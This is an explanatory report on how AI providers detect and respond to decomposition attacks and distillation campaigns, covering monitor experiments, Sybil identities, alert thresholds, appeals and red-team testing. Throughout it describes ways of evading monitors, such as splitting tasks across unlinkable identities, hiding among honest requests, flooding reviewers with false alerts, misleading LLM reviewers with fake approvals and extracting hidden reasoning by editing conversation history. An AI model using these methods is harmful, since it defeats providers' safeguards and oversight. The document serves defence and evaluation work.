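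With stable groups and the same 1% limit, an ideal monitor can keep attack success at zero only if the attacker has one attempt at each piece. The lowest possible success rate rises to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. Refusals do not improve the monitor's later decisions, because a refusal does not reveal whether it stopped an attacker or an honest customer. A provider could refuse the chosen piece every time anyone requests it, but then honest customers who need it would never get it.

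A provider that cares about the average task instead of the least protected one can do better by concentrating on tasks with a piece that few honest customers request. Even when every group is new, stopping a quarter of the tasks this way affects 2.23% of the controls, about half as many as stopping every task a quarter of the time.

### The experiment

The researchers began with 500 invented computer security tasks, which they ran only in an isolated environment. They used nine for development and put the other 491 through a fixed selection procedure. For 262 of these, DeepSeek's models refused the whole task, a local model with its refusals removed could not complete it alone, and the answers to the separate pieces passed automatic tests and worked together. The main data set contains the 91 tasks that had at least ten matched controls for every piece.

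The researchers created the controls by having language models rewrite each piece as an honest request, varying the language, organisation and setting. They kept a rewrite only if its answer passed the same tests as the attacker's. They also collected 1.5 million ordinary requests, mostly from WildChat.

They then compared ten policies, including no defence. Each policy was meant to block at most 1% of matched controls and 0.5% of ordinary requests. They set the thresholds on separate tasks, so some policies exceeded a cap in the final test of 21 tasks.

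| Policy | Attack success | Matched controls blocked | Ordinary requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Word patterns in the current request | 94.6% | 1.32% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 100% | 0% | 0.50% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Comparison with known harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 0% |
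| Judge that reads neutral descriptions of requests | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tally of pieces, identified by similarity | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Tally of pieces, identified perfectly | 0% | 22.34% | 0% |

The best policy within both caps still let 97.6% of attacks succeed. On 11 other task families that the monitors had not trained on, every policy within the caps let at least 99% succeed after one attempt and 100% after two. These rates cover only tasks whose plan had already worked without a defence. The plan worked for just over half of all 491 tasks.

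Most of the monitors detected the purpose of the requests. Five of eight scores separated the attacker's pieces from ordinary traffic with an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99. But after the researchers deleted a stock opening that appeared only in the matched controls, those scores separated the pieces from the controls with an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.54.

The experiment's design makes that second result almost inevitable. For each piece, the researchers rotated which request counted as the attacker's without changing anything the monitor saw. The test therefore measures how monitors perform when the attacker is indistinguishable from honest customers, but it can't show how often that happens.

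Monitors did better when fewer honest customers requested the same pieces as the attacker. With about one matched control per attack request, attack success against the running summary was 40% after one attempt and 84% after five.

### Why the earlier tests looked better

TwinGate and the clustering monitor blocked nothing in this experiment, although both had done well in their developers' own tests.

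| | TwinGate, original test | Clustering monitor, original test | Re-test of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless traffic | General questions, and harmless tasks split into pieces | Recordings of coding and web-browsing agents | Requests for the attacker's own pieces, and ordinary requests |
| The defence succeeds if | It blocks at least one piece | It refuses at least one harmful request | The attacker never obtains some necessary piece |
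| Attacks caught or stopped | Over 76% of goals | 66% to 87% of campaigns | None |
| Harmless traffic blocked | Under 0.2% of requests | 1.5% to 3.1% of conversations | None |

The choice of harmless traffic probably explains most of the difference. Neither original test deliberately included honest people asking for the same things as the attacker, so a monitor could do well by recognising the kind of request that attackers make. In the re-test, a monitor that does this also blocks the matched controls.

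The definition of success matters less when the attacker has only one attempt. If every piece is necessary, blocking one piece stops the attack under any of the three definitions. If the attacker can try again, a monitor can refuse one request, which counts as a success in both original tests, and still fail to stop the attack.

Sun and colleagues measured completed attacks in their live test of TwinGate and found that further attempts barely raised the success rate. No honest customers were asking for the same pieces in that test, so TwinGate could block everything that resembled the attacker's earlier failures. This explains the apparent contradiction with the later result.

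Technical flaws in the re-test also weaken its zeros as evidence about the two products. The TwinGate adaptation read only the first 64 tokens of each request, although typical requests had 1,300 to 1,800. After the researchers fixed this, TwinGate separated the pieces from ordinary traffic with an AUC of 0.78. It still blocked nothing within the caps, because nearly every request closely matched an earlier one and the similarity scores were all close to their maximum.

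For the clustering monitor, the researchers replaced the original judge, GPT-4.1 mini, with a model of only two billion parameters that read at most 400 characters of each request. In almost all the held-out controls, those characters contained only background text and not the question. After the researchers removed the background, the judge gave nearly every request the same score. A stronger judge might have recognised more of the attacks, but it could not have overcome the bound if the attacker's requests and the controls were indistinguishable.

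### How far the result reaches

The tasks are synthetic and all involve programming for computer security, where automatic tests can determine whether a program works. In other fields, an attacker may be able to use a partial answer or find a missing piece in a library. Pieces may also be so specialised that blocking them would affect few honest customers.

Nobody has published data on how common matched controls are in real traffic, or how often their senders return under a recognisable identity. Public conversation datasets do not show who combines answers. The figures of 0.80% and 17.54% therefore describe two constructed extremes, and a real service could be anywhere between them.

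The 1% cap on matched controls is also a choice. In one of the paper's simulations, matched controls make up only 0.061% of harmless requests. At that share, the policy with perfect knowledge of the pieces could stop every attack in a single attempt while blocking about 0.016% of all harmless requests. The policy that identifies pieces by similarity could do the same while blocking 0.093%, if the provider knew in advance which threshold to use. Both figures are below the 0.2% that Sun and colleagues treated as negligible for TwinGate.

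The paper rejects this way of counting because adding unrelated traffic lowers the percentage of refusals without reducing their number. The refusals would mainly affect people such as security engineers, who might lose access to something they need every day. That objection is fair, but a provider might still accept these refusals to prevent a sufficiently dangerous task. The provider can calculate the harm from blocking, but must still judge how much harm the protection justifies.

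Finally, the attacker in the model can freely obtain unlinkable identities, but real attackers often leave links. In a 2025 case that Brown and colleagues cite, attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against thirty targets and split the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. The distillation accounts described earlier shared payment methods, templates and timing. But attackers who left no links would not appear in such reports, so the known cases probably make linking look easier than it is.

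The result also applies less directly to distillation, because its volume may be visible in the total even if no single account stands out.

### Linking identities and the Sybil problem

A provider can get around the bound by obtaining evidence that the requests do not contain, for example through reliable identity checks, or by limiting what an attacker can do with the answers.

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), studied peer-to-peer systems, in which computers cooperate without a central operator. He proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

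Without such an authority, two parties can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. But a party with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members. If the tests happen at different times, it can reuse the same resources and pass as any number. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones also fails once enough members collude.

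A model provider is in a better position because it decides whom to admit, but it usually relies on a bank, a telephone company or a government to establish who someone is. Douceur warns that apparently unrelated changes can undermine this kind of identification. His example is a proposed privacy feature that would weaken systems that identify computers by their network addresses. Virtual payment cards cause a similar problem for a provider that treats each card as a different customer.

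Central certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, according to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*. The survey notes that limiting each person to one certificate takes manual or in-person checks in practice, which can be costly and slow. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Honest customers would have to hand over documents and wait for approval, and some lack documents the provider accepts. Certification also does not stop an attacker who takes over a certified customer's account.

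### Making identities costly

A provider can instead make each identity expensive. If each one costs $20, for example, an attacker who needs five identities for a decomposition attack pays $100, while one who needs 25,000 for distillation pays $500,000. A fee is therefore a much better defence against distillation than against decomposition attacks, although it also makes repeated attempts at decomposition more expensive.

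The price of the first identity may be misleading. *Identity Amortization* (2026) distinguishes between restricting who can obtain an identity and determining what each additional identity costs. For example, if one telephone number can verify ten accounts, the attacker gets ten identities for the price of one number.

Defenses that charge a fee or use up participants' resources also burden honest customers. *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (2020) objects to systems that require participants to keep using computing power or other resources even when nobody is attacking. A fixed fee also affects customers unequally, since $20 is trivial for a company but may exclude a student in a poor country.

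A provider can also make new identities less useful by distrusting newcomers, as the monitor did when it blocked the first request from each new group. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises Friedman and Resnick's analysis of cheap pseudonyms, which found that this distrust is inefficient. Friedman and Resnick proposed free pseudonyms that nobody can replace, and showed how to create them with standard cryptography. This would spare honest newcomers the fee and the suspicion. But a customer banned by mistake could not start again under a new identity, so the provider would need a good appeals process.

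### Verified access and limits on answers

A provider can require verification only for sensitive capabilities, which leaves most customers unaffected. Matched controls then come from customers it knows, and refusing these capabilities to everyone else works no matter how often an unverified attacker tries. This also denies access to students, hobbyists and new companies that have a legitimate need but no approval.

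Restricting pieces of an attack to verified customers works best when few ordinary customers need those pieces. If an attack consists of common programming questions, the provider would have to verify almost every programmer. The provider also cannot tell from verification what an approved customer does with the answers, so it still has to monitor approved accounts for misuse or theft.

Limits on answers address this last problem more directly. A provider could run generated code in its own isolated environment and return only the result, or restrict which tools an agent can use. An attacker who never receives the code cannot combine it with other pieces elsewhere. However, most honest developers also need the code for their own products.

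The provider could also check each answer before releasing it and remove details that would make it useful as part of an attack, although this cannot reveal who will combine the answers. Honest customers would then get less complete answers. They would also wait longer, because the provider cannot take back text it has already shown and so must hold each answer until it has been checked.

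## Setting alert thresholds, responding and testing the system

A provider that can link some of an attacker's requests still has to decide how much suspicion justifies an alert and how to respond to one. Both decisions depend on how rare attacks are, because when nearly all traffic is harmless, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts.

### Why most alerts are false

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare a condition is when interpreting a test for it. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among healthy people far outnumber the sick.

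As an illustration, suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions in a day and 100 of them are hostile. Its detector catches 76% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless ones. These rates resemble TwinGate's, although TwinGate's apply to goals and requests rather than sessions. The provider gets 76 true alerts and about 20,000 false ones, so about one alert in 264 is real. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 420 people working eight-hour shifts.

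| Detector (illustrative) | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% recall, 0.2% false positives | 76 | 20,000 | 0.4% |
| 100% recall, 0.2% false positives | 100 | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| 76% recall, 0.02% false positives | 76 | 2,000 | 3.7% |
| 76% recall, 0.00076% false positives | 76 | 76 | 50% |

Perfect recall would barely help the reviewers. For half the alerts to be genuine, the provider would have to flag fewer than one in every 130,000 harmless sessions. Axelsson reached a similar conclusion for a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, only about 2% of its alerts would be genuine if it also flagged one in every 1,000 harmless records.

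Axelsson also considered how people react to false alarms. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its signals are false. He cites old security lore that an intruder should try to get past an alarm while the building is in normal use, because staff are then used to false alarms and less likely to react. An attacker could similarly train a model provider's reviewers to ignore alerts by filling their queue with harmless requests that look suspicious, so a sudden rise in false alerts is also worth investigating.

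Screening twice can reduce false alerts with little extra computation. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a defence against jailbreaks in which a small probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that examines both sides of the conversation. The whole system increases computation by about 1%. If a second screen removed 99% of the false alerts in the example and kept 90% of the true ones, about 68 true alerts would remain among 200 false ones. The gain would be smaller if both screens made mistakes on the same topics.

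### Requiring several flags in a group

The provider can also wait for several flags in the same linkable group. Suppose it sorts the 10 million daily sessions into 200,000 groups of 50 and raises an alert only when a group has at least five flags. A harmless group has 0.1 flags on average. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance of five or more is about 6 in 100 million, so the provider should expect about one false alert every 80 days.

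This works only if the grouping brings the hostile sessions together.

| Hostile sessions in a group of 50 (illustrative) | Chance that the group raises an alert |
|---|---|
| 1 | Almost none |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 50 | Almost certain |

If the 100 hostile sessions fall into 100 different groups, the provider will almost never get an alert, even though the detector flags 76 of the sessions. Grouped alerts therefore work much better against large campaigns with observable links than against a short decomposition attack from separate identities.

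The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that false flags are independent. Sessions in one group often share a topic, and a classifier tends to make the same mistake on similar requests. If a harmless topic draws false flags in 10% of sessions, a group of 50 has five flags on average and raises an alert 57% of the time. If just 100 of the 200,000 groups were like this, they would produce about 57 false group alerts a day. These groups would contain only about 500 of the day's 20,000 false flags, so the provider would hardly notice them in the overall false positive rate.

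The provider can give each topic its own threshold. To make false alerts on this topic about as rare as on an ordinary one, it would have to require 20 flags in a group of 50 sessions. A group made up entirely of hostile sessions would still easily exceed that threshold, with about 38 flags. But a group with ten hostile sessions and 40 harmless ones on the same topic would have about 12 flags and would usually go undetected. The provider has to choose between missing diluted campaigns on sensitive topics and reviewing many honest groups, and the number of reviewers it has will probably determine which it chooses.

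### After an alert

An alert might cover a group of 50 sessions in which nine flagged sessions concern programs that read other programs' memory. Both malware and debugging tools do this. An analyst should start by looking for a harmless cause that the sessions share, since this takes little time and explains many alerts. The analyst can check whether a software vendor released an update that day, a course set an assignment, or the provider itself changed the classifier. The flags could also be due to chance. If the topic's normal rate of false flags is 10%, nine or more of 50 sessions will be flagged by chance about 6% of the time.

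If no such cause explains the alert, the analyst widens the group. The search should use the links that formed the group, such as a payment method or a template, and not the flags, because a search for flagged sessions will always find a high share of flags. In a wider group of 400 sessions, a harmless topic would produce about 40 flags, give or take six, if errors are independent once the topic is known. A total of 42 would be a reason to close the case, and 90 would be strong evidence of another cause. The analyst should stop widening when the next link is as weak as a shared VPN address.

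Someone then has to read the sessions. A language model can read far more of them than a person can, but it may repeat the classifier's mistakes, and attackers can write text to mislead it, like the fake approvals in Brown and colleagues' red-team exercise. A sensible division of labour is for a model to read every case and a person to read those that could lead to a ban, along with a random sample of those the model dismissed.

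Reviewers should see some randomly chosen unflagged sessions from the same accounts. If they see only the most suspicious sessions, unrelated users can look coordinated, as in the earlier example of the robotics club and the security cameras. The random sessions may show a student working through a textbook, or they may show only more of the suspicious activity.

After choosing a response, the analyst records the outcome as confirmed, harmless or unresolved, and gives the reason. The provider should not count unresolved cases as harmless when it retrains its detector. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) argues that false positives deserve as much analysis as true ones because there are so many of them. A model provider could use a record of false alerts by topic to set the topic thresholds described above.

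Case records cannot show what the detector missed. In the example, 24 hostile sessions remain among nearly 10 million unflagged ones, so a random sample of 10,000 from that group would contain 0.024 hostile ones on average. The provider therefore has to plant attacks itself to measure recall.

### Choosing a response

The right response depends on the probability that the alert is correct and on the harm done if it is not. Let *p* be the probability that an account is hostile, *H* the harm a response would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm the response would do to an honest customer. The response is worth taking if *p* × *H* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means

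*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a mistaken identity check does a tenth as much harm as a correct one prevents, a provider can justify the check once the probability that an account is part of an attack reaches about 9%. If a mistaken ban does nine times as much harm as a correct one prevents, the provider needs a probability of 90%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but even rough estimates show why a provider should not use one threshold for every response.

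| Response | Effect on an attack | Harm if mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Silent observation | None at first, but it may reveal more of the campaign | Loss of privacy |
| Slower service | Delays distillation, with little effect on a task that needs a dozen requests | Late work, and failures in software that needs quick answers |
| Extra verification | Makes each identity more expensive | Delay, disclosure of documents, and exclusion of people who lack them |
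| Reduced capability | Withholds the answers the attacker wants | Worse answers, perhaps without the customer knowing |
| Ban | Stops the account, though the attacker may replace it | Loss of the service, including for the customer's own users |

Silent observation does the least harm to an honest customer, but it works poorly against a decomposition attack, which may be complete before the analyst has finished reading. It suits a distillation campaign better, because a day of watching gives the attacker only one more day's answers and may reveal the other accounts. Observation also reduces privacy more than it seems to if staff read conversations that would otherwise have been deleted automatically.

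According to TechInformed, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because attackers most often used those routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Targeting the checks this way is efficient, but it puts the burden of verification on students, researchers and small firms, the customers least able to spend time proving who they are.

A provider can reduce an account's capability openly, by switching off a tool or moving the account to a weaker model, or secretly, by altering the answers, as the American security agencies recommended for suspected distillers. The customer can see an open restriction and complain. Secret alterations leave an attacker unsure whether the data are good, but an honest customer would be equally unsure and might rely on a damaged answer in their work. A provider should therefore need far stronger evidence for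 secret alterations than for an open restriction, even though secret alterations cause fewer complaints.

### Appeals and linked accounts

The formula treats *C* as fixed, but a good appeals process lowers it, because a ban that the provider reverses within a day does much less damage than a permanent one. The customer needs to know that the provider has acted, what type of violation it suspects and which dates are involved. The provider can withhold the exact signs it used, since revealing them would help attackers. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal. If the appeal succeeds, the provider should also remove the finding from its training data, the records of linked accounts and anything it has sent to other companies.

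The share of bans reversed on appeal is a bad estimate of the false positive rate for accounts, because many wrongly banned customers will open an account with a competitor instead of appealing. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts and 50 of them belong to honest customers. If 20 of those customers appeal and 16 succeed, the provider would reverse 1.6% of its bans, even though 5% were wrong. A provider can get a better estimate by having independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans, whether or not anyone appealed.

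The greatest danger is punishing every account in a linked group, because strong evidence that a group contains a campaign does not show that every account in it takes part. In the earlier example of linking by network, template and payment, about one link in 21 was wrong. At that rate, banning 1,000 linked accounts would hit about 48 accounts unrelated to the campaign. The problem is worse when accounts are linked only through a chain of other accounts. Some groups, such as the reseller networks, also deliberately mix ordinary customers' requests with distillation.

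The provider can use the group's activity to establish that a campaign exists, then consider what each account did. Using the campaign's template hundreds of times is evidence against an individual account, while an identity check is enough for an account whose only link to the campaign is a shared card issuer. Similarly, when one end user misbehaves behind a business customer's API key, the provider should block that user's identifier, if it can, before considering cutting off the business.

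### Anthropic's measures of October 2026

Anthropic has combined several of these responses against distillation. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that, on "early evidence", new methods had reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. This figure counts only the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, which Anthropic says have fallen by a factor of 10 to 100, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Reasoning tokens make up the text that Claude writes for itself before it answers. Distillers value this text more than the final answers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

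Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, but according to its support page, a user could get Claude to decrypt and print it by editing earlier parts of the conversation. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that new accounts can no longer make such edits. Some honest developers had to update their software as a result. Without the update, the service may drop blocks of reasoning from the conversation, which can make the model produce significantly more output and raise the developer's bill.

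Anthropic also introduced a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. The company claims a false positive rate below 0.1% and says the system is "roughly as robust" as its safeguards against helping to build bioweapons. CNN Chile describes the 0.1% as legitimate requests that the filters might block, which suggests that the rate is measured per request rather than per account. If users sent 10 million harmless requests, a rate just below 0.1% would mean almost 10,000 were wrongly blocked. These errors do little damage if they are spread across many users, but a developer whose ordinary work resembles extraction might be blocked every day.

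The remaining measures target users who persist. Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, some in less than two hours, and set stricter usage limits for repeat offenders. Since 24 September it has also charged for blocked requests in areas where it estimates the false positive rate is below 0.1%. The charge makes large campaigns more expensive but does less to deter probing. At an illustrative five cents per request, the 12,000 test requests described in Anthropic's September report would cost $600, a negligible amount for a company that trains models. Honest customers also pay for wrongly blocked requests unless Anthropic refunds them.

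Anthropic measured the reduction on its own platform. The news reports do not give the starting amount, the dates compared or the counting method, and they mention no outside check. They also give no figures for recall, wrongful bans or successful appeals. CNN Chile reports that extraction was too small to measure on some days, and that Anthropic turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic. The claim that Anthropic blocked a great deal of traffic is fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent a loss of revenue.

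The remaining distillation is harder to measure, because Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose recognised distillers take 90 units of data and unnoticed ones take 10. If the new measures stop 99% of the recognised extraction and none of the rest, Anthropic would report a 99% fall when the total had fallen by about 89%. The gap would widen if the blocked distillers learned to imitate the unnoticed ones.

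Distillers can also move to other models. CNN Chile reports Anthropic's claim that Zhipu tried to distil Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards degraded its attacks, and switched to an older Claude model and another laboratory's model. Anthropic expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely, and concedes that it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to evade the new defences. The 90 to 99% figure therefore describes the first weeks, when attackers had had little time to adapt.

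### Sharing between providers

Anthropic has asked the rest of the industry to help because distillers spread their traffic over Anthropic's API, cloud platforms and other developers. Suppose a campaign runs 50 sessions at each of five providers, and each provider flags three sessions. None reaches the alert level of five flags, but together they have 15 flags in 250 sessions, where false flags at a rate of 0.2% would average only 0.5. To combine their counts, the providers need a shared identifier, such as a hash of the prompt template or payment card.

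Providers publish less specific information about attacks than they share privately. Techzine's *Anthropic blocks misuse of Claude for cybercrime* notes that Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described cases of misuse but gave no network addresses or prompts. *The Criminalization of AI* reproduces text in which Anthropic says it sent the authorities technical indicators from one of these cases, an extortion campaign. Public descriptions help other providers recognise a method, while private indicators let them search their logs for a particular attacker without revealing which traces identified that attacker.

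Sharing information between companies also helps with attribution, as it did for some of the February campaigns, but it raises privacy concerns. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reports a user's remark that Anthropic seems to be advertising how easily it can identify its customers. *The Criminalization of AI* mentions public concern about the company sending user information to authorities. Sharing between companies makes both concerns more serious, because a customer who gave one company a card number did not expect its competitors to search for it.

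Mistakes spread through sharing as well. If provider A reports a card as suspicious, B may ban an account that uses it and report the ban, and A may then take B's report as independent confirmation. To prevent this, each shared record should contain the original observation, its source, how confident the source is, and an expiry date. Expiry matters most for network addresses because distillers use residential proxies, and an address that carried an attack last month may now carry only the household's own traffic. A provider that receives an indicator should treat it as a reason to investigate an account, and look for evidence in its own traffic before banning it. Corrections after a successful appeal have to reach every recipient.

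### Testing the system

A provider can test its system by planting known campaigns in real traffic. It can replay past attacks with their original timing and number of accounts, and simulate kinds of attack it has not yet seen. The simulated accounts need payment details, network addresses and sign-up dates, or the test will cover only the detectors that analyze prompts.

Test traffic should mix hostile and harmless sessions in close to their real proportions. In the illustrative day above, hostile sessions were a thousand times rarer than in the most diluted test by Brown and colleagues, which had 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation. At that test's false positive rate of 1.47%, a service with 10 million harmless conversations a day would interrupt 147,000 of them. The researchers also report that their monitor's advantage over a standard one shrinks as harmless traffic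 grows, so results at 100 to one may overstate how well the design would work in real use.

The test traffic should also include honest groups that resemble campaigns. These include the classes, vendors' customers and resellers' pools discussed earlier, as well as model evaluations, security firms and matched controls for the pieces of split tasks. The provider should report the false positive rate separately for each kind of group, because an average over all groups could hide the fact that a detector flags every university course.

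The provider also has to keep the data for building the detector separate from the data for testing it. Splitting by time means training on the earliest weeks, setting thresholds on later ones and testing on the latest, so that the test includes new models and changing customers. Splitting by campaign means keeping all of a campaign's sessions on one side. If the provider scatters them at random, the detector can learn a campaign's template in training and recognise it in the test, so the result doesn't show whether it would catch a new attacker. Campaigns that share an operator or the same software should stay together for the same reason.

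Replayed attacks do not change when the provider blocks an account, so the provider also needs to test against live attackers who can return under new identities. Brown and colleagues' red team launched more than 100,000 attacks, could see the monitor's suspicion scores and could reset its memory. This access helps find flaws quickly, but a real attacker cannot erase the monitor's memory, and earlier failures may make later attempts easier to recognise. The test should therefore include runs in which the attacker cannot reset the memory, each new identity costs the attacker a realistic amount, and the provider records the attack success rate after each attempt.

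In distillation tests, the live attacker should also adapt its training. *The Distillation Game* (2026) concludes that researchers should judge defences against a "student" (the model being trained) that adapts to the defence, and that strong distillation remains difficult to stop. A provider could train a small model on the data the simulated distiller collected and measure how much the model improved. This takes more compute than counting tokens, but it would show whether losing 90% of the data hurts the distiller.

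The provider should measure recall per campaign. Suppose a test contains one campaign of 9,000 sessions and nine smaller ones with 1,000 sessions between them. A detector that catches every session of the large campaign and none of the others has 90% recall by session but only 10% by campaign. The provider should also report recall by type and size of campaign, because a high average may come entirely from catching distillation campaigns.

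Some campaigns are never detected, which complicates measuring time to detection. Leaving them out makes a detector look faster whenever it misses the hardest cases, while counting them at full length, as Brown and colleagues do, mixes speed with recall. It is clearer to report the share of campaigns caught after 10, 100 and 1,000 requests, and also after set numbers of hours, since a slow attacker can be caught after few requests but many weeks.

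Fast detection matters because it limits the harm an attack does before it is blocked, and the provider should measure that harm directly. For distillation, the measure is how much useful data the attacker collected before the block, and for decomposition, it is whether the attacker had already obtained all the necessary answers. For hacking, Brown and colleagues labelled the stages of an attack, which can be used to measure how far it got before detection. A standard monitor typically caught an agent while it was still gaining access if the agent split its task within one conversation, but an attack spread over separate contexts could complete essentially the whole break-in before being caught.

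The number of campaigns tested limits the precision of these results. If a system catches 15 of 20 campaigns, its measured recall is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. Repeating the same attacks with different background traffic does not solve this. Brown and colleagues ran 50 attack tasks against five samples of background traffic, which shows how much the background matters but still covers only 50 attacks. Measuring false alarms takes even larger samples. To show with 95% confidence that a system flags fewer than one in 100,000 harmless groups, the provider would have to test about 300,000 independent harmless groups without a false alert.

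Before letting the system block anyone, the provider should run it on live traffic for several weeks with its responses switched off. Analysts can work through the alerts as they arrive, so the provider will learn whether the analysts can keep up.
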